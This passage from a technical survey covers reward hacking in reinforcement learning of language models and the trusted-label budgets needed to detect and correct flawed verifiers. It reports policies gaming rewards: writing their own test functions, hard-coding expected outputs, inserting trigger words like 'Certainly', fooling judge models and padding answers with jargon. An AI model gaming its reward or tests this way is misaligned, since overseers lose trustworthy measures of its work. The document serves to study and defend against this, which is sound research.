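GRPO also gives rare successes large weights. When only one program in a group is accepted, it gets a weight of 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The trick also appears more often in larger groups, in 1.6% of groups of 16 and 6.2% of groups of 64.

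The effect of group size also appears in practice. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a known loophole. In one version, the prompt mentioned but did not show the function that would run the tests, so the policy could write its own. They noted when half of the outputs first exploited the loophole. Runs with larger groups reached that point sooner, and so did runs that trained on easy problems first, possibly because this left the hard problems for the end, when few real solutions competed with the exploit.

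The rate at which a policy exploited the loophole before training was a poor guide to how soon it would reach the halfway step. Some policies with higher starting rates took much longer than policies that had rarely exploited it, and repeated runs of the same setup also differed. In a second version, the prompt showed a few example tests, and programs could earn the reward by passing only those. At first, many of the wrongly accepted programs were genuine but faulty attempts at the task, and far fewer hard-coded the expected outputs. Hard-coded programs eventually became the most common, so an audit before training would have drawn attention to the faulty attempts instead of the hard-coding.

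Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that uses a few low-compute runs to learn how exploits spread. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median halfway step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of 11%, while an estimate from five runs of the larger model had an error of 24%. It also helped them find orderings of the problems that roughly doubled the time before the exploit took over. However, the simulator needs a detector that already recognises the exploit, so it cannot replace a search for unknown exploits.

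A rare exploit does not always become common during training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also tested models that they had fine-tuned, before reinforcement learning, on about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit. These models all still started reinforcement learning with almost no exploitation, but two Qwen models came to exploit the reward in 80 to 90% of their outputs at the peak.

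### Why feedback has to come from outside

Everitt and colleagues proved an impossibility theorem that every learner's worst-case loss is at least half the maximum. The theorem assumes that any true rewards and any corruption are possible, and that the learner's only evidence is its own observed reward.

A second theorem assumes a much easier task, in which some states are certainly safe, at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt, the learner can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful. With only two corrupt states among n risky ones, a learner can still miss an average of 1 − 1/n of true reward per step, or 0.99 out of a possible 1 when n is 100.

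The safe states do not help because a learner in ordinary reinforcement learning observes a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, every reading about showers comes from the corrupted sensor. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets the learner observe one state's reward from another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

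They prove that the learner can then find every true reward in finite time if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. For example, suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. If reports from both states give the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 1, those must be the true rewards, since any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. A learner that saw each state's reward only from that state would still have three possibilities.

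For a language model, an expert's judgment of an answer is decoupled feedback, because an answer that fools the verifier does not necessarily fool the expert. But the theorem requires outside feedback about every state, and a trusted set covers only labelled answers and similar ones. If the policy starts writing a new kind of answer, the verifier is again the only source of evidence about it. The theorem also assumes that corruption depends on the state the learner is in when it receives a report, not on the state the report describes. An answer that fools both the verifier and the expert violates that assumption.

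### Delay, plateau or collapse

The damage an exploitable error does depends on what the policy has to do to trigger it. Egashira and colleagues tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added one artificial error at a time to a perfect verifier and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. Before training, the models answered 21% and 16% of new sums correctly. The table shows their accuracy afterwards.

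| Error added to the verifier | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Normal training | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
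| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Wrong rejections usually only delay learning, because the policy can learn to avoid them. When learning is delayed, accuracy lags behind normal training but ends up at a similar level, though OLMo had not fully caught up in the runs with random errors. In an extreme test where the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both still improved at arithmetic.

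In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. In a collapse, accuracy falls because the rewarded behaviour interferes with answering correctly. The policy can write "Certainly" before a careful calculation, but the "python" trigger led it to replace the calculation with code that it could not run.

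The initial error rate did not predict the outcome. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but final accuracy was lower than when it accepted them on both sides, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range presumably teaches the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

To explain the difference between plateau and collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t as

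C(t) = average of A*(y) over the outputs y that contain t

where A*(y) is the output's GRPO advantage calculated from true rewards. In a group of four with one right answer, a trigger that appears in the right answer (1.73) and one wrong answer (−0.58) has an average of 0.58. A trigger that appears only in wrong answers has an average of −0.58.

They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one per run. Four examples show the pattern:

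| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that tend to accompany right answers spread along with them and cause a plateau, whether they start out common or rare. Phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers cause collapse if they start out common. This happened with "reason step by", where the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. If they start out rare, they fade, as "let me verify" did when the policy learned to answer correctly without it.

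All these phrases appeared in at least 5% of outputs at the start of training, so the results do not show what happens at 0.1%. But rare, unhelpful phrases faded, which fits the earlier calculation that a rare trick stays rare if the policy can earn plenty of reward without it. The reliability of the false reward also matters. When "python" earned it only half the time, training was almost normal, probably because right answers earned more reward.

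The three outcomes were the same across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, real verifiers may have several interacting flaws, and developers can calculate the conditional advantage only for a trigger they already suspect.

### Using a trusted verifier for some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the perfect verifier would fix these failures. When they used it once every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, the same schedule slowed the collapse but didn't prevent it. To prevent it, they had to use the perfect verifier every second step.

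This difference makes sense given how the flawed verifier affects training between the perfect verifier's steps. In a plateau, the flawed verifier soon accepts nearly everything, so its steps have little effect and the perfect verifier supplies most of the useful training. In a collapse, the flawed verifier's steps push the policy away from right answers, and using the perfect verifier for one step in ten is not enough to reverse this.

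The policy usually kept the trigger under both schedules. It learned to include the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100% while true accuracy improved. A high false positive rate therefore does not by itself show that training is failing. If people have to supply the trusted verdicts, the repair also requires a lot of labor. With 256 outputs per step, using the trusted verifier every 10 steps requires 12,800 verdicts over 500 steps, and using it every second step requires 64,000.

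### Choosing which labels to buy

Trusted labels are more useful if a developer uses them where the false reward misleads the policy most. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that grade their own work. For each mathematics problem, the policy writes eight answers, and the most common final answer becomes the answer key. This works at first, but when the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it and makes it more common. Later answer keys become less accurate, and training eventually collapses.

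The value of a trusted answer can be measured by the distance between two lists of GRPO weights, one computed by grading against the true answer and the other by grading against the majority's answer. Suppose five answers say 14, which is wrong, and three say 12, which is right. Grading against the majority's answer gives each 14 a weight of 0.77 and each 12 a weight of −1.29, and grading against the true answer reverses the signs. The distance is 5.66, the largest possible with eight answers. If all eight are wrong, grading against the true answer sets every weight to zero, so the distance is at most 2.83. The trusted answer then prevents a harmful update, but none of the eight answers is right, so there is nothing to reinforce. If the majority is right, the distance is zero and the trusted answer changes nothing.

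A developer cannot calculate this distance before getting the trusted label, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts it. A small classifier estimates how likely the majority is to be right, using signals such as the spread of answers, their length and the policy's internal activations. CARE keeps the majority answer as the key for the most reliable problems, giving less weight to those with lower estimates. For the others, a second classifier predicts the distance, and CARE requests trusted answers where it is largest, up to 20% of all problems. It drops the remaining problems from the update. The new labels help train both classifiers.

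The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3.

| Source of the answer keys | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Majority, plus 20% trusted at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Majority, plus the 20% with the largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE, 20% trusted | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
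| All trusted | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Random labels barely helped, and training still collapsed. The scores of the collapsed runs look respectable, probably because Wang and colleagues aim for the best checkpoint of each run. Some random labels go to problems where the majority is already right, but this does not fully explain the collapse. When a preliminary test was limited to problems where the majority was wrong, training still collapsed with random choice, while choosing by the true distance largely prevented collapse. The wrong keys left in place therefore matter a great deal, as random choice leaves many of the most misleading ones, which then make later keys worse.

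Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding doubtful feedback. CARE beat even choosing problems by true distance, a method that kept using the majority's key for every problem without a trusted label. The baselines also improved when they trained on their trusted labels alone. Targeting also contributed, since CARE's scores fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice among the doubtful problems.

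### Labelling the policy's current outputs

CARE obtains answer keys, which stay correct however the policy's answers change. A trusted verdict on a single output gives little information about kinds of output the policy has not yet produced. If the developer labels the trusted set only once, they therefore cannot assume that a correction for exploitable errors will keep working as the policy is optimised. The practical remedy is to keep labelling samples of the policy's current outputs throughout training.

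Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 trusted verdicts. Using them all at the start gives a 63% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 0.1% of outputs, and probably only once. If the developer instead checks 100 outputs at each of ten points during training, each sample will probably miss the trick while it is that rare. But once the trick reaches 3% of outputs, the next sample has a 95% chance of containing it.

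The samples should be frequent because exploits can spread quickly. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which policies exploited artificial biases in a judge model after 68 to 478 steps, and another in which runs that collapsed mostly settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. An audit every 200 steps could miss the entire change.

The developer should also sample accepted outputs separately, especially on problems the policy rarely solves. In the programming example, only 0.12% of the starting programs earn a reward, but five in six of those use the trick. Checking a dozen accepted programs would almost certainly expose it, while checking 500 programs drawn from all outputs probably would not.

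Once an exploit appears, updating the error rates in the correction formula is not enough, because the formula still gives the exploit the same reward as a real solution. The developer has to change the verifier, the reward model or the training problems. Even then, the policy may find another weakness. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers retrained a judge on the strings that had fooled it. This prevented all eight earlier collapses, but a new search found strings that fooled the retrained judges in 9 to 31% of cases. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for reward models, where retraining on updated human feedback slows the damage but each round helps less than the one before.

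### When training reward and trusted reward separate

With fresh trusted labels, the developer can also compare the average reward that the policy receives in training with the average reward that the trusted judge would give the same outputs. If the training reward keeps rising while the trusted judge's reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably exploiting an error.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton first mapped this pattern in detail for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. They optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, then levelled off or fell. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)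 attributes such failures to optimisation pushing the policy towards unusual answers, on which the reward model may be unreliable.

The most recent large-scale follow-up is *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew up to 8,192 answers from a fixed policy, picked the one the proxy scored highest and looked up its gold score. They then recorded the best average gold score each proxy could reach with any number of answers.

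This peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain required far more data than the last. For the smallest proxy, this curve fitted with an R² of 0.992, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The same pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The theory also implies that the divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would allow only about 2.3 more units (the natural logarithm of ten).

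Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so their study does not show what happens when a policy can generate new ones. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning on legal questions. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers filled up with citations and legal jargon and lengthened until they hit the length limit.

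Gupta and Joshi report that the two rewards also diverged with other reward sources, from about step 250 with a rule-based checker for logic puzzles and near step 450 with a fine-tuned judge model. In a run that used the policy's majority answer as the answer key, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose.

The two rewards do not always follow this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. A steady gap is therefore less worrying than a growing one. The trusted reward can also rise when something is wrong. In the programming example, it rises from 0.02% to 16%, and the problem shows only in comparison with the training reward, which rises to 96%.

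With rewards of 0 and 1, the gap between the average verifier reward and the average correct reward equals the share of outputs that the verifier wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects. If the policy learns to avoid a format that the verifier wrongly rejects and also learns a trick that it wrongly accepts, the gap grows by the sum of the two effects. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections grow by the same amount, the gap stays the same. Developers should therefore count the two kinds of error separately.

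The comparison also depends on the trusted judge being harder to fool than the training reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write answers that also fooled the separate gold judge. One such policy reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

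## How many trusted labels are needed

The trusted sets described so far range from one reference image per class in *TrainRef* to the 20% of training problems for which CARE obtains answers. A bigger set does not always help, since CleanRM's gains levelled off at about 60% of its trusted labels. The number needed depends on the task: a few dozen labels may be enough to tell which of several explanations of the data is right, while catching a fault that affects one output in a thousand can take thousands of labels.

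### Estimating a noise rate

Suppose a developer rechecks n randomly chosen labels and finds that a share e of them is wrong. The usual 95% interval for the true noise rate is

e ± 1.96 √(e(1 − e)/n)

With 20 errors in 200 checks, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take 4.2 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many checks. About 150 checks are enough to distinguish 25% noise from 40%, the range over which Gao and colleagues found that added noise becomes much more harmful. The margins are then about 7 and 8 points, so the two intervals barely avoid overlapping.

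The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the developer finds none, it gives a margin of zero, as if the labels were certainly perfect. The developer can instead rule out noise rates that would make this result unlikely. If the true noise rate is e, the probability of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − e)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once e is more than about 3/n. Finding no errors in 300 checks therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the noise rate is below about 1%.

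In both formulas, n counts only the labels used to estimate the rate in question. Only good answers help estimate μ, the rate at which annotators reject good answers, and only bad answers help estimate ν, the rate at which they approve bad ones. If 90% of answers are good, 200 random checks include only about 20 bad ones, and an estimate of 30% for ν has a margin of error of 20 points. Estimating separate rates for 20 kinds of prompt takes roughly 20 times as many checks as estimating one overall rate. On CIFAR-100, even with 2,500 trusted images, Gold Loss Correction had only 25 for each row of its matrix.

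Mistakes in the rates grow when the developer uses them in a correction. The corrected share of good answers is

(approval rate − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose half of the answers are good and annotators approve half of all answers. If both error rates are really 10% but the developer measures ν as 15%, the formula gives 47% for the share of good answers. If both are really 40% and the developer measures ν as 45%, it gives 33%. The same five-point mistake lowers the estimate by 3 points in the first case and 17 in the second, because the formula's denominator is much smaller in the second.

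Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the variance of this estimate. With an unlimited supply of untrusted labels, it is

[(1 − g)² ν(1 − ν)/m₀ + g² μ(1 − μ)/m₁] / (1 − μ − ν)²

where g is the share of good answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the trusted set. The table applies the formula to a case where half of the answers are good, the trusted set has equal numbers of both kinds, and the developer wants a margin of 5 points.

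| μ and ν | 1 − μ − ν | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 0.8 | 220 |
| 20% each | 0.6 | 680 |
| 40% each | 0.2 | 9,200 |

A developer who ignored the untrusted labels and counted the good answers in a random trusted sample would need about 380 trusted labels, however accurate the untrusted judge was. Correction therefore saves trusted labels only when the untrusted judge is fairly accurate. If the judge mislabels good and bad answers at the same rate, it has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if good answers are much more or less common than bad ones. Lee and colleagues measured seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough there for correction to beat direct counting, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

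Choosing the mix of good and bad answers in the trusted set reduces the margin of error slightly. If 80% of answers are good, μ is 10% and ν is 30%, the best split of 200 trusted labels is about 145 good answers and 55 bad ones. This lowers the margin to 7.7 points, from 8.4 with an even split. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each type to estimate the best split.

### Finding a rare fault

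The 3/n rule also works in reverse. If a fault affects a share p of outputs, about 3/p random checks give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 300 checks for a fault in 1% of outputs and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. A single example may look like an accident, and a 95% chance of seeing the 0.1% fault at least three times takes about 6,300 checks. Estimating how common that fault is to within a fifth of the true value would take far more, about 96,000.

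Targeted sampling can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a fault affects 0.1% of all outputs, and two verifiers disagree on 2% of outputs, which include 80% of the faulty ones. The fault then affects 0.1% × 0.8/0.02 = 4% of the disagreements, so about 75 checks there are enough. This reduces the number of labels by a factor of 40, which is the disagreements' share of the faults (80%) divided by their share of all outputs (2%).

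Targeted checks save labels only if the developer guesses correctly where the faults are. Verifiers that share an error will agree on it, so some checks should still be random. Three hundred random checks would probably catch any fault that affects at least 1% of outputs. The developer also has to convert fault rates within a targeted group into rates across all outputs. If a fault appears in 4% of a group that makes up 2% of outputs, those cases are only 0.08% of all outputs, though the fault may also occur outside the group.

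### Measuring a policy's true average reward

The correction by error rates uses the trusted labels only to learn how the verifier errs, and ignores how many of the trusted answers are good. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use both kinds of information. Their method starts from the verifier's average reward on a large number N of outputs, then subtracts the verifier's average error on n outputs with trusted labels:

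estimate = average verifier reward (N outputs) − average of (verifier reward − trusted reward) (n outputs)

variance = σ²(verifier reward)/N + σ²(verifier reward − trusted reward)/n

The first term is negligible when N is large. The second is small when the verifier is usually right, because most of the differences are then zero.

For example, suppose a verifier accepts 78% of 100,000 outputs. On 200 trusted outputs, it wrongly accepts 12 and wrongly rejects 16, so it underestimates the share of good outputs by 4/200, or 2 points. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 80%, with a margin of error of 5.2 points. Using the 200 trusted labels alone would give a margin of 5.5 points, so this verifier adds very little. A verifier that wrongly accepted 2 and wrongly rejected 3 would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points, which would take roughly 1,250 trusted labels without a verifier.

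A poor verifier can even make the estimate worse. For rewards of 0 and 1, the method helps only if the verifier and the trusted labels disagree on less than about g(1 − g) of outputs, where g is the share of good ones. That limit is 16% when 80% of outputs are good but below 5% when 95% are. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids the problem by adjusting how much the verifier counts:

estimate = average trusted reward + λ × (verifier average on all outputs − verifier average on trusted outputs)

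Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the verifier. In the first example, the best value is about 0.56, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points. Reaching that margin would otherwise take about 300 trusted labels.

The verifier must not have learned from the trusted labels used to correct it. If a developer fine-tunes a reward model on 200 labels and then measures its errors on the same 200, the errors will look too small. The simplest remedy is to train on half the labels and measure on the other half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the split, so that every label is used for both training and measurement, and reports narrower and more stable confidence intervals than a single split gives.

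The trusted outputs must also come from the policy that the developer wants to measure. Suppose the verifier always accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and the trusted labels come from an early policy that was right half the time. The verifier overrated that policy by 10 points. Subtracting those 10 points from a later policy's 78% gives 68%, although the later policy is right 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues point out that the correction by error rates avoids this mistake, because it depends only on those rates and not on the share of right answers. In this example, it gives (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%. However, it needs more labels for the same margin of error and fails if the error rates change.

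A judge's error rates often differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology, one judge had a J (1 minus the sum of its two error rates) of 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's error rates for both could make the worse model look better, with an uncertainty interval that seemed to rule out a mistake. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, and extra labels on the wrong model's answers do not reduce it. A developer comparing five checkpoints of a policy should therefore plan on a separate trusted sample for each, at least until the error rates prove stable.

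### Choosing among explanations of the data

Sometimes the untrusted data narrow the possible explanations to a few, and the trusted labels are needed only to choose between them. For example, a single correct label would show whether FA-DPO has learned the right preferences or the exact opposite, however many comparisons the untrusted set contains.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) calls the general version of this problem semi-verified learning. The learner receives a few verified examples and a large dataset in which an unknown share α, possibly well below half, is genuine. The rest can be anything, including data an attacker designed to mislead. The learner uses the large dataset to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and then uses the verified examples to choose from the list.

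The list can be short because false data that resemble the genuine data can shift the answer only slightly, while very different false data form a separate cluster, which the learner can treat as another candidate. When a quarter of the data are genuine, a false cluster must also contain about a quarter of the data to look equally plausible, so the data can contain only a handful of such clusters.

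Choosing from a list of candidate reward models takes few trusted labels because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose there are four candidates, one that agrees with every correct label and three that are each wrong on at least 20% of comparisons. A wrong candidate matches the labels on k random comparisons with probability at most 0.8ᵏ, so 19 labels give at least a 95% chance of ruling out all three. With 1,000 candidates, 45 labels are enough.

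Real candidates all make mistakes, so more trusted labels are needed. If the best candidate agrees with 90% of trusted labels and the others with 70%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees the same 95% chance of picking the best one with 205 labels for four candidates and 496 for 1,000. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap in agreement rates, so telling 90% from 85% could take 16 times as many labels. Labeling only comparisons on which the candidates disagree would reduce the number.

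How small the genuine share can be depends on how much each person contributes. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study reviewers who each give yes-or-no verdicts on r randomly chosen items. They prove that a fixed number of verified items, regardless of how many items there are in total, is enough to recover nearly all the true values if the share of good reviewers is above

1/(2 − 2p)ʳ

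where p is the rate at which good reviewers make random errors. With ten items each and no errors, more than one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough. With 10% errors, it takes more than one in 357.

The proof uses a counting argument. Ten yes-or-no verdicts can form 1,024 patterns. If good reviewers make up more than 1/1,024 of the total and never err, the true pattern for any set of ten items appears more than 1/1,024 of the time. At least one other pattern must then appear less often than that, and the learner can rule out every pattern that does. Applied to all the overlapping sets of ten, these exclusions leave a limited number of substantially different answers, and the learner uses the verified items to choose one. If good reviewers make up exactly 1/1,024 of the total, the bad reviewers can make every pattern equally common, so the large dataset contains no information.

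This result requires an enormous number of reviewers, growing roughly as nʳ for n items and r verdicts per reviewer. For 1,000 items, that means about a million reviewers with two verdicts each, or about 10³⁰ with ten. The fixed number of verified items can also be large. For the fast algorithm, it grows with 2²ʳ, a factor of about a million when r is 10, though a much slower method needs far fewer. Still, the idea suits preference data with several groups of annotators. The "good" reviewers could be a minority whose preferences the developer wants to learn, and the developer could use the verified labels to identify which group's answers to recover.

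Researchers often study how to find the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. When only a fraction α of the points, less than half, are genuine, earlier methods could list only candidate centres that were off by more than a standard deviation, so even the best choice from the list was inaccurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) showed that a longer list can contain a candidate within any chosen error ε, and that its length need not depend on d. The number of trusted points needed to choose from this list grows as log²(1/α)/ε⁴.

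Averaging trusted points alone takes about d/ε² of them. Ignoring constants, the untrusted data reduce the number of trusted labels needed only when d is larger than log²(1/α)/ε². If a quarter of the points are genuine and ε is a tenth of a standard deviation, that threshold is about 190 dimensions. But at this accuracy the method would also need far more untrusted points than anyone could collect, so the result is mainly theoretical. Chen and colleagues add that another 2025 paper, by Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, posed the best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

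### Training on the trusted labels

A developer can also skip these methods and train only on the trusted labels. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weaker Than You Think* on eight English text datasets whose noisy labels came from simple sources such as keyword rules. They compared several methods for learning from noisy labels, including Learning to Reweight, all of which used a set of trusted labels to choose settings or weights. Fine-tuning a language model on the trusted labels alone did better in almost every case.

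The advantage held even for small sets. On three of four text classification tasks, fine-tuning on ten clean examples per class beat COSINE, one of the best methods for noisy labels. Classifying relations between words required 10 to 20 clean examples per class. Finding names in text required 50 clean sentences on one dataset and 400 on another, where the 400 equaled 0.3% of the number of noisy sentences. COSINE did better when there were fewer than five clean examples per class.

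Simply training on the noisy labels first and then on the clean ones also matched or beat the elaborate methods, even when those methods finished with the same training on clean labels. But with 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences for the name-finding tasks, the noisy labels improved performance by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Clean labels that contradicted the noisy ones were the most useful. Performance fell markedly when more than 70% of the clean labels matched the noisy ones, probably because matching labels do little to correct the bias learned from the noisy labels.

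Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that the older tasks were too easy. They confirmed that on four of six such tasks, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match training that also used noisy ones. They then tried harder tasks with more carefully written rules. Sorting product reviews into 31 categories and banking questions into 77 took more than 1,000 clean labels. On a third task, finding unfair clauses in terms of service, the 200 available clean labels were not enough.

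The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels is 13 per class when spread over 77 classes, close to the earlier figure of ten, and 32 per class when spread over 31. In the terms-of-service data, more than 90% of sentences belong to one class, so a random 200 would contain fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. Twenty preference comparisons, ten for each of the two possible labels, are probably too few to train a reward model, because the reasons for preferring an answer vary much more than the labels do.

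Larger models seem to need fewer trusted labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on labels bought with a fixed budget, at $1 for each accurate label and 10 cents for each less accurate one. With up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, training on many cheap labels and then some accurate ones worked best. From about $1,024, cheap labels were no longer worth buying. On a set of exam questions, Llama 3 70B learned most of what it could from 256 accurate labels, while the 8B model did not reliably do so even from 1,024. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. Ten examples can hardly teach a subject, so they presumably showed the model which of its existing abilities to use. This result probably won't carry over to tasks where the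 model lacks the knowledge.

### When untrusted data still add value

A simple case shows how much biased data can contribute. Suppose a developer wants to estimate an average, such as the share of good answers of some kind. The mean of n trusted labels has a variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of one label. An unlimited supply of untrusted labels gives an estimate with no variance but a bias of b. If the developer puts a weight of w on the untrusted estimate and 1 − w on the trusted one, the mean squared error is

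(1 − w)² s²/n + w² b²

The error is lowest when the untrusted estimate gets a weight of (s²/n)/(s²/n + b²), where n is the number of trusted labels, s² is the variance of a single label, and b is the bias of the untrusted set. The error is then the same as that of n + s²/b² trusted labels, so the untrusted set, however large, adds as much as s²/b² trusted labels. For yes-or-no labels that split evenly, s² is 0.25, so a set with a bias of 5 percentage points adds as much as 100 trusted labels, and one with a bias of 2 points adds as much as 625.

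If the developer pools all the labels and the untrusted ones far outnumber the trusted ones, w is close to 1 and the error is about b². Pooling is then better than using the trusted labels alone only while n is below the same number, s²/b². Choosing a better weight requires at least a rough estimate of b, which also has to come from the trusted labels.

Random errors leave no such bias once the developer corrects for the flip rate. More untrusted labels then always help, although each adds little when the noise is high.

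*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) measured the turning point on medical images. A general biomedical model supplied the untrusted labels, and a smaller network trained on a mixture of these and expert labels, with each kind weighted by how many there were. The table shows results for detecting cancer in tissue samples, measured by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with cancer above a random image without it.

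| Expert labels | Expert labels only | With 50,000 untrusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.846 |
| 50 | 0.832 | 0.846 |
| 100 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| 5,000 | 0.970 | 0.874 |

The untrusted labels stopped helping once there were about 100 expert labels. On skin images this happened between 20 and 50 expert labels, and on chest X-rays between 250 and 500. The X-ray figure is an average over 15 label categories, whose individual thresholds ranged from 50 to more than 5,000, so one overall count can be badly wrong for a particular kind of case.

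To test whether the pattern of errors mattered, Xu and colleagues took correct labels for the tissue images and flipped 27% at random to match the biomedical model's error rate. Adding 50,000 of the resulting labels to 1,000 expert labels raised the AUC to 0.958, while adding the model's own labels lowered it to about 0.85. The result reversed on the X-rays, where most findings are rare and random flips create many more false positives than there are true cases.

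They propose adding untrusted labels only if a network trained on the expert labels alone is less accurate on a trusted validation set than the source of the untrusted labels. This rule correctly predicted whether the extra labels would help in 39 of 42 settings. It is easy enough to try on reward models, but with 50 validation labels, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of 11 points, so the rule is reliable only when the two accuracies are far apart. It also assumes that the developer trains on both sets of labels together. Training on the untrusted labels first and the trusted ones last, as Zhu and colleagues did, may keep the untrusted labels useful with a larger trusted set.

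### Counts for each job

| Job | What determines the count | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a noise rate | The noise rate and the square of the margin | 10% ± 3 points takes about 380 labels |
| Show that a noise rate is low | 3 divided by the limit | No errors in 300 checks puts the rate below about 1% |
| Estimate the share of good answers from error rates | The square of 1 − μ − ν | ± 5 points takes about 220 labels at 0.8 and 9,200 at 0.2 |
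| Find a rare fault | Its frequency in the outputs sampled | A fault in 0.1% of outputs takes about 3,000 random checks, or 75 in a group where it affects 4% |
| Measure a policy's true average reward | The variance of the verifier's errors | 200 labels give ± 5.5 points alone and ± 2.2 with an accurate verifier |
| Choose among candidate reward models | The logarithm of their number and the square of the accuracy gap | A gap of 20 points takes at most 205 labels for 4 candidates and 496 for 1,000 |
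| Train a classifier directly | The number of classes, their balance and what the model already knows | About 10 labels per class on easy text tasks, and over 1,000 in total on two harder ones |
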